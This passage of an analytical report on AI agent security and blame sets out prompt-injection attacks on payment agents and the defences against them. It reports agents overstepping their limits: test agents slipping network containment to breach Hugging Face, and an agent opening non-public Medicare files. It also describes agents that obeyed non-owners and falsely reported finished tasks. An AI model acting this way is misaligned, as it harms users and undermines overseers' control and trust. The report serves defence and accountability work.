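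Checking every action is also difficult in practice. OpenAI had restricted the network access of the test agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but the agents could reach a shared service for downloading software packages. This service made internet requests on their behalf and let supposedly isolated runs communicate. The paper reasonably attributes the breach to faulty implementation, because the checks should have covered the service too. But explaining every breach this way would rule out any breach as evidence against containment.

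Xiang and colleagues had argued two months earlier that some security decisions need a model:

1. Agents work in changing conditions, so a plan fixed at the start will often fail.
2. When the plan changes, the agent's permissions often have to change too.
3. Written rules can't always tell whether a change serves the user's task, because that depends on meaning and context.
4. A model can make this decision with acceptable risk if the system strictly limits what the model sees and what it may decide.

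The new billing address illustrates the third premise. A simple rule can check that the address has the right format, but not whether it belongs to the replacement service or to an attacker. Xiang and colleagues would limit the model's exposure by showing it a structured description of the proposed change instead of the web page behind it. They also suggest having a model write a check before the agent reads anything. For Alice, the check might accept only the number in her entry's account field and ignore all free text, including Mallory's message.

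Their fourth premise is the weakest, because a structured description can still contain facts that the attacker supplied. "Change Alice's account from 2208 to 4471, reason: new bank" is short and tidy but false, and a model that sees nothing else can't detect that. Xiang and colleagues argue for this proposal but don't test it. They accept that it can't provide a complete guarantee and aim to make easy attacks fail, as they would against a sensible human assistant. This may be good enough for a coding agent whose work someone reviews. It is less reassuring for irreversible payments, because an attacker who can reach thousands of agents needs only a few of them to make a mistake.

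Both papers argue that the surrounding system should enforce a policy, and both accept that the policy must change as the agent works. They disagree about who may approve the change. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects to using a language model as the final check because nobody can specify exactly which actions it will allow.

Letting a model add permissions is riskier than letting it remove them. An attacker who fools a model that can only remove permissions can stop useful work, but everything the policy already forbade stays forbidden. In a payment agent, fooling a model that can add permissions may let the attacker take the money. Such an agent could therefore let the model remove permissions freely but ask the user before adding a recipient. A debugging agent needs new permissions so often that its user would probably stop reading the requests, so Xiang and colleagues' case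 for using a model is much stronger there.

### Someone has to write the policy

Santos-Grueiro's policies for CXI covered 24 tools and other endpoints, with 149 fields in total. Someone had to decide whether each field needed protection and, if so, which sources could fill it. His first audit found 18 problems, 9 of them severe. They included values cleared without specifying which field they could fill, and approvals accepted in ordinary language. He fixed them, but most operators will know less about the system than its designer. Qu and colleagues expect hand-written policies to become impractical where users can install many third-party tools.

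A policy that is right for one request can also be wrong for the next. Xiang and colleagues show this with CaMeL's payment rule, which requires the recipient to come from the user. If the user says "Please pay the bill from xyz@abc.com", the rule blocks the payment because the account number comes from the bill. If the user asks the agent to repay Joe for a bouquet from a particular shop, the agent may look up the price online. The rule doesn't restrict the source of the amount, so an attacker could plant a false price and make the user overpay.

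### Turning a request into permissions

A policy written for a single request could avoid both errors, but someone has to derive it from the user's words. "Pay Alice what I owe her" doesn't specify which Alice, which records show the debt or whether a disputed invoice counts. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls for a formal policy that allows and forbids the same actions as the request in every situation the agent could reach. An ambiguous request doesn't define a single set of actions for the policy to match. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a request to summarize "urgent" emails, which even a perfect model couldn't interpret without knowing what this user considers urgent. The agent has to ask her or learn from her earlier choices.

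Other details aren't known when the task begins. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to invite a new colleague to Slack and says the details are in a message from Bob. The tightest permission would let the agent invite only the person Bob names and add her only to the channels he lists. Nobody can write that permission until the agent has read the message, so the policy has to depend on the kind of text it is supposed to guard against.

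Sometimes the user's request itself lets retrieved data decide what the agent does. Both successful attacks on Garby and colleagues' agent came from a task that told it to read a file and pay as the file instructed. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a fraudulent payment request. The agent's plan endorsed the contents because the agent couldn't do the task otherwise. When the researchers disabled endorsement, the attack failed, but the agent could no longer complete such tasks. CaMeL's designers found the same case in their tests and excluded it from the attacks that CaMeL is meant to stop.

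### Judgments the agent is allowed to make

Even a precise policy may have to leave some choices to a model. Qu and colleagues assessed 11 defences using their four integrity properties, which cover the agent's instructions, data flow, judgment and tools. Five of the defences protect OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that runs add-ons from outside developers.

| Defence | Main method | Instructions | Data flow | Judgment | Tools |
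|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor, PIA-Detection | Detect injected text | Partial | Partial | Partial | None |
| TaskShield | Has a model compare each call with the user's goal | Partial | Partial | None | None |
| Progent | Restricts calls through written policies | Partial | Only what the policies cover | None | None |
| DRIFT | Has a model check departures from the plan | Partial | Partial | None | None |
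| CaMeL | Fixes the plan and tracks values | Full | Full | None | None |
| NemoClaw (OpenClaw) | Confines the agent in a sandbox | None | None | None | Partial |
| SafeClaw-R (OpenClaw) | Checks actions and add-ons before they run | Partial | None | None | Partial |
| IronClaw, SeClaw, SecureClaw (OpenClaw) | Combine several measures | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |

"Full" means that the defence provably enforces the property. CaMeL's "full" rating looks generous, since Garby and colleagues found leaks in its tracking and note that it has no comparable proof of soundness. "Partial" can mean very little. For example, PromptArmor is rated "partial" for judgment because removing an injected instruction sometimes also removes text that would have biased the agent.

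No defence in the table fully protects an agent's judgment. Qu and colleagues explain that judgment is harder to protect than a tool call because an agent comparing reviews has to read them, whereas a system can keep a stranger's text from influencing the agent's choice of tool.

Suppose the user asks the agent to find a plumber for under £200 and pay the deposit. Mallory runs a plumbing firm and has filled a review site with fake praise for it. In CaMeL, the quarantined model reads the reviews and returns a firm's name, which the policy must accept for the agent to do the task. FIDES could restrict the answer to five firms the user has already vetted, limiting the reviews' control to about 2.3 bits. CXI could ensure the agent pays the deposit only once, to the chosen firm's registered account. If Mallory's firm is one of the five, his reviews can still win it the job.

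## Responsibility: who can fairly be blamed

If Mallory's fake reviews win his firm the job, he deserves blame for cheating the user, even though the agent followed every rule and no check failed. A party can also help cause a loss without deserving blame for it. When the agent sends Alice's money to Mallory, the payment requires both her request and Mallory's message, but nobody would blame her for asking.

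Responsibility here means being fairly open to blame. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) contrasts a person who deliberately deceives someone with a person who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. Both cause something bad to happen, but we would normally blame only the first.

### Control and knowledge

On most accounts, a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if she caused it, had some control over what she did, and knew, or was in a position to know, what it might lead to. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes control as being able to choose freely among suitable alternatives. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) describes the knowledge condition as some form of awareness of the action's possible moral consequences.

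A party can deserve blame for an outcome without being able to bring it about reliably. Mallory may succeed only once in 500 attempts and still deserve blame for that success. The other parties can usually be blamed if they could have prevented the loss with reasonable precautions.

In the £200 payment to Alice, suppose the lookup returns Mallory's message and the agent pays him instead.

| Party | Could it have prevented the payment? | What did it know? | Blame |
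|---|---|---|---|
| Mallory | Yes, by not writing the message | He intended the result | Clear |
| User | Yes, by typing the number herself | Probably not that strangers' messages could redirect her payment | Little or none |
| Operator | Yes, by accepting account numbers only from the directory | That models sometimes obey injected text, or it should have known | Probably some |
| Provider | Only in part, by training the model to resist | Roughly how often attacks succeed | Depends on what it told the operator |
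| Model | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |

The operator can't easily plead ignorance after the National Cyber Security Centre's public warning about prompt injection, but it might say that the provider's model made the mistake. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) answers this defence by separating the model from the program around it. It argues that the program determines whether and how to carry out the model's output, however inappropriate that output is. The program is ordinary software, so the choice belongs to the operator who wrote it. This is a good reason to blame an operator whose program executes every proposed payment, but a weaker one if the provider had misled the operator about how well the model resists attacks.

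*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) places more responsibility on the user. It suggests that users remain responsible for foreseeable actions they delegate, by analogy with a principal who acts through an agent. The paper is about agents that break into computer systems to test them, and their users are often professionals who know the risks. The same rule would assign much less responsibility to a bank customer, who may not know that the agent reads strangers' messages.

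### Changing the facts

Suppose the user saw a warning before the payment: "This account number came from an unknown sender and does not match the directory." She clicked "yes" without checking. She had the relevant fact and could have stopped the payment, so she deserves some of the blame. This doesn't reduce Mallory's blame, because blame isn't a fixed amount for the parties to divide. A notice before every payment that "AI can make mistakes" would be different because it contains no information about this payment, and an operator who relied on it should expect users to stop reading it.

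Next, suppose the user asked only for a summary of her inbox, and the agent paid Mallory because the operator had given it a payment tool it didn't need. This is the clearest case for blaming an operator. The user had no reason to think about payments, while the operator could have prevented the loss by removing the tool, without having to predict what Mallory would write.

In a third version, the provider knew from its own tests that 2% of attacks succeeded. Releasing the model could still be reasonable, since every model fails sometimes and a 2% rate may be acceptable for an agent that drafts replies. If the provider published the rate, an operator who then allowed irreversible payments took the risk knowingly. If the provider hid the rate while advertising the model for banking, more of the blame falls on the provider, because the operator couldn't make an informed decision.

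The final case has no attacker. The directory lists two people called Alice, and the agent pays the wrong one. Nobody intended this, so blame would require carelessness. The operator may have failed to take the obvious precaution of making the agent ask when two names match. If the operator did include that check and the model failed to follow it in a way that careful testing had never revealed, there may be nobody to blame.

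### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, give numerical definitions based on structural causal models. They use "responsibility" more narrowly than this report does, for how close an outcome came to depending on one factor, and they suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. If the factor was a cause of the outcome, its degree of responsibility is

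1 / (1 + k)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that factor alone. If it wasn't a cause, the degree is 0. When a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one supporter's vote became decisive, so each supporter has a degree of 1/6. When the candidate wins 6–5, every supporter's vote is already decisive, so each has a degree of 1.

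In the earlier example, either of the two poisoned documents is enough to make the agent pay Mallory. The payment depends on one document only if the other is removed, so k = 1 and each document has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. The user's request has a degree of 1, because there would be no payment without it. These degrees add up to 2, whereas the Shapley values for the same case, 2/3 for the request and 1/6 for each document, add up to 1.

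If the payment needed both documents, each would have a degree of responsibility of 1. With nine interchangeable documents, each would have a degree of 1/9, so an attacker can again lower each document's degree by planting more of them. If an investigator treats the planting of all nine as a single act, that act has a degree of 1.

The order of events can also matter. Chockler and Halpern describe Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks accurately at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, so Billy's throw isn't a cause and has a degree of responsibility of 0. Similarly, if the agent paid Mallory after reading one document and never opened the other, the unread document would have a degree of 0, although whoever planted it may have had the same aim.

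Degree of blame adds what the party believed before acting. It is the party's expected degree of responsibility:

blame = Σ over situations s of P(s) × responsibility in s

P(s) is the probability that the party assigned to situation s. Chockler and Halpern illustrate the difference with a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the others have 0. All ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

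Suppose different attackers planted the two documents, and each was certain his own would work. An attacker who knew about the other document has a degree of blame of 1/2. If he thought his was the only document, his degree of blame is 1, even though his degree of responsibility was 1/2. If he thought there was an even chance of a second document, his degree of blame is 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1 = 3/4.

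Suppose the user thought there was a 1% chance that an attack would redirect her payment. In the 1% case, the theft depends on her request, so her degree of responsibility is 1. In the other 99% there is no theft, so it is 0. Her degree of blame is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01. This is the same whether she imagined one poisoned document or two, because the theft could not happen without her request either way.

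A person's degree of blame depends on which beliefs the investigator uses to calculate it. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a doctor who doesn't know that a drug is dangerous for patients with high blood pressure. His degree of blame for a patient's death is 0 judged by what he believed, but high judged by what he should have known. If a clear warning had put the user's risk at 30%, her degree of blame would be 0.01 judged by what she believed and 0.30 judged by what she should have believed. After the theft, it is clear that her request contributed, and the figure rises to 1. Using that figure would blame her for not knowing what became clear only afterward.

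### What the formulas leave out

Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions, and they acknowledge that moral judgments need both. The results can be absurd. Suppose Mallory sends his message to thousands of agents and believes that each attempt has a 0.2% chance of success. When one succeeds, his degree of blame for that theft is 0.002. The user thought there was a 1% chance of an attack, so her degree of blame is five times his. The formula assigns the victim more blame than the thief because she was more pessimistic about the agent, and it has no term for his intent to steal.

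The formula for degree of responsibility has no term for duty either. The operator could have prevented the theft by restricting the account field, and Alice could have prevented it by phoning the user and reading out her account number. If either action alone would have stopped the payment, each omission has a degree of responsibility of 1. We blame the operator because it had a duty to protect the user from this kind of loss, while Alice had no duty to phone. The investigator has to know who owed what to whom before using the formula, or the result will include everyone who might have helped.

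The definitions also don't account for the effort of acting differently. Typing an account number takes the user a few seconds, while redesigning a payment system might take an operator months. An investigator deciding whether either was careless would have to compare that effort with the risk.

Even so, the definitions capture something about how people judge. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado on groups playing a game of counting triangles. The Chockler–Halpern model predicted how participants assigned responsibility better than either a simple test of whether one player's answer changed the result or a measure of how far off each player's answer was. The factors the definitions leave out vary a great deal between Mallory and the user, but hardly at all between players in such a game, who have the same task and presumably no wish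 to harm anyone.

### Many hands

Blame is harder to assign when many people contribute to a loss and none of them does anything obviously wrong. *A Tech Blame Game*, an article from the New England Board of Higher Education, credits the political scientist Dennis Thompson with naming this "the problem of many hands". It warns that searching for one culprit can scapegoat an individual and hide a fault in the system.

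The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea of "many hands" to computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) recounts that she listed it as one of four barriers to accountability. The other three were developers dismissing errors as unavoidable "bugs", people blaming the computer as if it were a moral actor, and companies owning software without being liable for it. All four can arise when an agent pays the wrong Alice. The provider can call the error a known limitation of language models, the operator can blame the model, and the user can say she only typed a name.

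Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes a chain from developer to operator, user, agent, tools and action in which no link is obviously responsible, and notes that attackers can exploit this. Chu adds that individually authorized actions can combine to cause harm. For example, one team might let an agent read customers' emails, another might let it update saved account numbers, and a third might let it pay saved contacts. Each permission is reasonable alone, but together they allow a stranger to redirect a payment by sending an email.

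Involving more teams doesn't necessarily make each team's contribution matter less. If the theft needed all three permissions, each has a degree of responsibility of 1 under Chockler and Halpern's definition. But each team could foresee less, because none saw the whole arrangement. The best solution is therefore to make somebody responsible for checking how the permissions combine. The operator is usually the natural choice because it assembles the agent, and an operator that never checks this is careless even if every team did its own job properly.

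### The responsibility gap

Matthias argued in 2004 that nobody can fairly be blamed for what some machines do. He starts with ordinary machines, whose manuals specify what they will do, so an operator who runs one takes over both control and responsibility. If the machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer is responsible.

A machine that learns upsets this arrangement, because its behavior depends on what it encounters in use. In one of Matthias's examples, an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office building leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Nobody in the building chose this behavior either, and a person often can't supervise such a machine quickly enough to correct it. Matthias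 concludes that it would be unjust to blame people for something they couldn't control, but that society won't give these machines up and so faces a responsibility gap.

Matthias's argument applies fairly well to agents. A language model's weights usually stay fixed while it works, but the text it reads changes what it does, and the provider can't predict that text. Matthias writes that the programmer hands part of the control to the environment, which for an agent includes the attacker, Mallory.

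Most attacks leave no responsibility gap, because the attacker, Mallory, knew what he was doing and could have refrained. He therefore meets both conditions for blame, however unpredictable the model was. A negligent operator usually meets them too. Even if it couldn't predict the model's next action, it could know that an agent with no payment tool can't make a payment.

The harder case for critics of the gap is a provider or operator that took reasonable care but knew that some failures would happen. A provider that expects an attack with a 0.2% success rate to reach 10,000 agents can't foresee which users will lose money, but it can be almost certain that some will, so it can't claim that it couldn't have known. Matthias dismisses this kind of knowledge too quickly when he says in a footnote that a statistic about how many elevators work well is no guarantee against errors and so doesn't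 help to settle responsibility. Whether releasing the model was wrong then depends on its benefits, the available safeguards and what the provider told its customers. In another footnote, Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a product without properly advertising its dangers.

His claim that society can't do without learning machines is also weaker here, because he has in mind tasks that simple programs can't do, such as planetary exploration and medical diagnosis. A customer can pay Alice through an ordinary banking form, so an operator that uses an agent instead has chosen to accept its unpredictability and can fairly be held responsible for that choice.

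The remaining case is a careful operator whose agent makes an unforeseeable mistake with no attacker involved. Matthias accepts that society already has accidents for which nobody is at fault, such as the loss of a remotely driven vehicle on Mars in a sandstorm, and shares their cost through taxes and insurance. The mistake with the wrong Alice may be another such accident. His worry still has some force, because a society that uses millions of agents could have many of these accidents, and the people who lose money may not accept that nobody was to blame.

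### Can the model be blamed?

Keshet argues that filling the gap by blaming the model is a mistake. To be morally responsible, an agent must be able to commit itself to an action, recognize the action as its own and answer for it. Its thoughts must therefore mean something to the agent itself. A thermometer's reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. A thermometer that gives a wrong reading is faulty, but it hasn't made a mistake in the way a person does.

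Keshet argues that a language model, like a thermometer, produces output without endorsing it. Drawing each token at random from the model's probabilities makes the output unpredictable, but doesn't make it a choice that the model endorses. Written reasoning doesn't either, because the model produces it through the same process. On Keshet's view, responsibility stays with designers, deployers, users and institutions.

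The opposing case uses a less demanding idea of agency. Beckers wants a definition of responsibility that can apply to current AI systems, based on causing an outcome and being aware of its moral consequences. Suppose the model writes that Mallory's message looks like fraud and that the directory lists a different account, then pays Mallory anyway. Its output caused the theft, it had represented the consequences, and it had an obvious alternative. We would blame a bank clerk who did the same. Defenders of this view can add that we don't directly observe a clerk's inner commitments either. We infer them from how the clerk responds to reasons, and models also respond to reasons, at least outwardly.

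There is also a practical argument for treating the agent itself as responsible. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that we normally hold a tool's operator responsible, but an autonomous AI system may have no human operator. It warns that responsibility could become so diffuse that it loses its force. If nobody runs an agent any longer, holding the agent responsible might at least leave someone or something to answer for what it does.

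A description of how a model computes its output doesn't mention commitments, but neither does a description of how neurons fire. Keshet allows that meaning might have a physical basis, so the mechanism alone can't show that a model lacks it. Keshet's account of training covers models that learn to predict human text, but omits that providers now also train them by rewarding some of their own outputs. The opposing case is no stronger, because it relies on treating the model's written reasoning as evidence of awareness, and such reasoning can have little effect on what a model does.

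Whether the model can be blamed matters little in the payment to Mallory. Even if it could share the blame, the operator would still be to blame for the access it gave the model, just as a bank is to blame for giving a dishonest clerk unlimited access to customers' accounts. The model can't repay the user, and the provider can retrain it without first deciding whether it was guilty. The practical danger is that an operator that blames the model may avoid questions about its own choices.

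### How people assign blame in experiments

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested how laypeople assign blame in a related case. They ran five online experiments in the UK and the US, one with 50 participants and four with about 160 each. In four of the experiments, participants read a story in which an AI system hacks hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank after talking to a user named Henry Brown. In the other, Brown hacks the accounts himself after talking to the AI. Participants then rated each party's causal role, blame and ability to foresee the outcome from 0 to 100. They also rated how likely the outcome would have been without that party.

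The researchers varied how much the AI decided for itself. In one version, Brown tells the AI to get money by breaking into the bank. In another, he asks it only to "generate money quickly", and it decides to hack accounts. In a third, the AI also sets the goal after Brown mentions his political ambitions. Later stories added the AI's developer, a company that had either ignored a danger its tests revealed or failed to test the system properly.

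| Story | User's blame | AI's blame | Developer's blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking | 87 | 47 | – |
| AI chooses the hacking | 50 | 74 | – |
| AI chooses the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 | – |
| User orders the hacking, developer ignored its tests | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| AI chooses the hacking, developer tested too little | 36 | 68 | 82 |

Participants blamed whoever decided on the crime, even when the user was further from the hacking than the AI. They also judged people more harshly than machines for the same conduct. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that an AI asked for money and Brown chose to hack accounts, participants rated his blame at about 94, compared with 74 for the AI in the original story. The ratings for one story could add up to far more than 100, so participants weren't dividing a fixed amount of blame.

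In the story where the AI chose the hacking, adding a negligent developer lowered the user's average blame from 49.7 to 36.4. Ratings of his causal role fell from 50.9 to 38.1, and ratings of his ability to foresee the outcome fell from 42.4 to 25.1. Carro and Lagnado found no significant change in the ratings of the AI and conclude that adding a human party affects judgments only of the other humans. When the user had ordered the hacking himself, adding the developer did not significantly change the user's blame.

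The evidence for that conclusion is thin. Average blame fell by about 5 points for the AI and 13 for the user, and the difference between these drops was not statistically significant. The comparison is also between separate experiments, and participants in the one with the developer were nearly nine years older on average. In the new story, the user went shopping and left the AI unsupervised, which should have made him look worse. Most importantly, his blame fell further, to 28.2, in an experiment with no developer. That story instead described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Participants blamed the tool slightly more than the model, 79 to 70. The user may therefore look less guilty whenever a story describes more parties or parts, whether or not any of them is human.

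Carro and Lagnado also say their results run counter to the responsibility gap, because people still hold humans responsible when an AI acts autonomously. But Matthias's claim was about whom we can fairly blame, and people may blame someone unfairly. The developer was also reckless or negligent in every story. Testing Matthias's claim would require a story in which the developer took every reasonable precaution and the AI hacked the bank anyway.

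## Accountability: who must answer, and what records they need

Accountability is an assigned duty to explain an outcome and bear its consequences, so someone may have to answer for a loss even if nobody deserves blame for it. Suppose an agent pays £200 to the wrong Alice because of a fault that careful testing would not have revealed. If the operator has promised to refund misdirected payments, it must still explain the error and return the money. A contract or a law can assign this duty before the agent makes its first payment, when nobody knows what might cause a loss.

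The party that pays for a loss can be different from the one that explains it. For example, an insurer might refund the user without knowing how the agent works, while only the operator could explain why the agent chose that account.

### Assigning losses in advance

Law often makes a party pay for a loss because that party could have prevented it most cheaply. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called this party the "cheapest cost avoider". In an invented example, customers make 100,000 payments a year through an agent, each of £200, and 1 in 1,000 goes to a thief, so the yearly loss is £20,000. The operator could prevent 90% of the thefts by spending £5,000 a year to restrict the account field. A customer could prevent a theft by spending two minutes checking the account number, which costs her 40p if her time is worth £12 an hour.

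The expected loss on each payment is only 20p, so the check isn't worth her time. If customers bear the losses, most will skip the check, and the operator has little financial reason to pay for the restriction. If the operator bears them, it can spend £5,000 to save £18,000. It can also cover the remaining £2,000 by charging 2p more per payment, instead of leaving ten customers to lose £200 each. Businesses are often assigned losses partly because they can insure against them or spread them in this way.

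The argument has limits. A customer who is sure of a refund may approve payments without reading the prompts, so liability rules often reduce a careless claimant's compensation. It is also hard to identify the one party that can reduce losses at the lowest cost when the provider could train the model to resist attacks and the operator could limit the damage from attacks that succeed.

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* assigns responsibility by position instead of cost. It argues that whoever receives an output can refuse it, so responsibility extends past the agent's owner to the end user, who has the final responsibility for choosing to use the service. It adds that a user who accepts the terms and conditions becomes responsible for safe use. This may suit a company that can test a product and negotiate its terms. But a bank customer can only refuse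 the service, not restrict the account field, so making her bear the loss would do little to prevent further thefts.

### Current rules

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. In the payment to Mallory, this could apply to the provider and the operator. Neither is automatically liable, because the person suing must still prove the rest of her case, for instance that the operator was careless. Defendants can also present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The operator could therefore argue that Mallory caused the loss, though this would be less convincing if the operator should have expected such an attack.

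The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) goes further by not requiring the injured person to prove carelessness. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for harm that a defect causes. The manufacturer would usually be the company that sells the agent, but the maker of a defective component, such as the model, may be liable too. Member states must write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date.

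An attacker's involvement doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect also contributed to the harm, but the injured person's own carelessness can reduce it. The Directive covers only death and injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that the owner doesn't use for professional purposes. It excludes purely financial losses, so a user whose agent paid £200 to Mallory would probably have to rely on other law. If Mallory's message had made the agent delete the user's family photographs, the Directive could apply.

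In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable for wrong information from its chatbot. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died, and got the reply that he could claim the discount after travelling. The policy on another page of the airline's website did not allow this. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages plus interest and fees.

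The decision doesn't bind other courts. It concerned false information rather than an action such as a payment, and there was no attacker. But because the claim depended on reasonable care, a company that had taken sensible precautions might have a better defence than Air Canada did if its chatbot repeated text planted by an attacker.

*Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns whether a user's permission entitles an agent to enter a website whose owner objects. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an agent that can shop through a customer's Amazon account. Amazon sued in November 2025. In March 2026, a federal judge in California granted a preliminary injunction, finding that Amazon could probably show that the agent entered accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. An appeals court put the order on hold later that month. Neither order was a final ruling.

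Under the judge's reasoning, the agent's maker must answer to the site even though the customer asked for the purchase, because the customer has authority over what to buy and how to pay, but not over who may enter the site, which is up to its owner. An attacker's involvement could matter more here than under the Directive, because the federal computer-crime law in the case covers intentional access. A company might argue that it never intended its agent to enter a site if an attacker's message redirected it there.

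### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI had trained the model and was running and testing the agent, so it was the provider, operator and user. No published account mentions an attacker. It should therefore have been easy to establish who had to answer, but nobody seems to have noticed the breach for almost two months.

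According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent had been asked to research medical spending and was working without the usual safeguards of public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare portal, run by the government agency Services Australia. The article draws on almost 100 pages of emails and messages released on 23 November.

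| Date in 2026, Australian time | Who learned of the breach |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | Apparently nobody, although the agent had retrieved non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team, while reviewing old runs |
| 10 September | Nobody new, because OpenAI's email to a public inbox for security tips went unread |
| 11 September | Services Australia's cybersecurity team, during a daily check of that inbox |
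| 15 September | The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's digital intelligence agency |
| 17 September | Senior advisers to the minister for government services |
| 19 September | The offices of the prime minister and other ministers, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber coordinator |
| 24 September | The public |

OpenAI therefore knew for at least 29 days before it sent the email, and the news then took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Services Australia rated the incident "low" in impact, and a briefing for the minister described it as having no regulatory implications. The agency's security chief also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. OpenAI was responsible for the delay before 10 September, but the agency also had no quick way to get the news from a technical inbox to the people accountable to the public.

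Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach, he complained about OpenAI's delay and said the investigation would also cover why government systems had missed the intrusion. OpenAI told Information Age that its models "took actions we did not intend". In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the company describes the information as aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact relatively minor. He also said the agents' activity on three other government sites appeared "entirely normal", which seems to conflict with the later account of a failed attempt to get non-public data from one of them.

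OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, and agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

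Kwon said OpenAI hadn't gone straight to ministers because staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he promised that the company would now notify those affected even when it doesn't fully understand what happened. He pointed to a more recent incident, which OpenAI had reported to the New South Wales government within 48 hours. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry they would welcome a legal duty to report, and acknowledged that notification was currently at their discretion.

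On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. Albanese said they included mandatory reporting, but the third recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only that the government "consider" it. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) makes the same point and adds that the recommendations set no start date. The government did not release the review's findings. It plans to introduce legislation in 2027 that would create a safety regulator, require rapid notification and allow financial penalties.

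ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a partly machine-edited summary of other outlets' reports, states that the agent broke none and that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government is considering an offence of failing to prevent serious misconduct by an AI system. Prosecutors would then have to examine the company's precautions, and could avoid arguing about whether it intended its agent to enter the portal.

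So far OpenAI has explained itself in public and paid for its own investigation, but no court or regulator has imposed any other consequence. OpenAI also chose when to tell the Australian government. A reporting deadline would have limited that choice, but the clock would have started only when OpenAI found the breach in August. To find the breach sooner, someone would have had to monitor the agent while it worked, as Kwon says OpenAI now does.

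### Agents that deal with several people

One company ran OpenAI's agent. An agent that shares a chat server or an inbox with several people can receive conflicting demands, and it may fail to identify which ones come from someone entitled to make them. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, persistent memory and command-line access, and placed them on two servers of the messaging service Discord. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with the agents and trying to make them fail.

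Each agent had an owner, who configured it and could revoke its permissions. Anyone else was a "non-owner", regardless of their display name. The agents sometimes complied with non-owners, disclosed sensitive information to them, or accepted a false identity. In one case, an agent facing a dispute about a confidential email had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email client. It did not properly verify that the sensitive information was gone.

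These cases show that such failures can happen, but not how often. The researchers gave the agents unusually wide powers, with no restrictions on tool use, encouraged participants to break them, and chose 11 cases as representative. They also describe five cases in which the agents did better, for example by refusing to help with a forged email. A system that checked who was asking before it ran a command might have prevented many of the failures.

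In the experiment, several agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise. They could also edit any file in their workspace, including their memory, daily logs and instructions. An owner who has to explain a deleted file therefore can't rely on the agent's account or its notes as evidence. Separate software has to write the record and store it where the agent can't change it.

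### Tracing an agent to its owner

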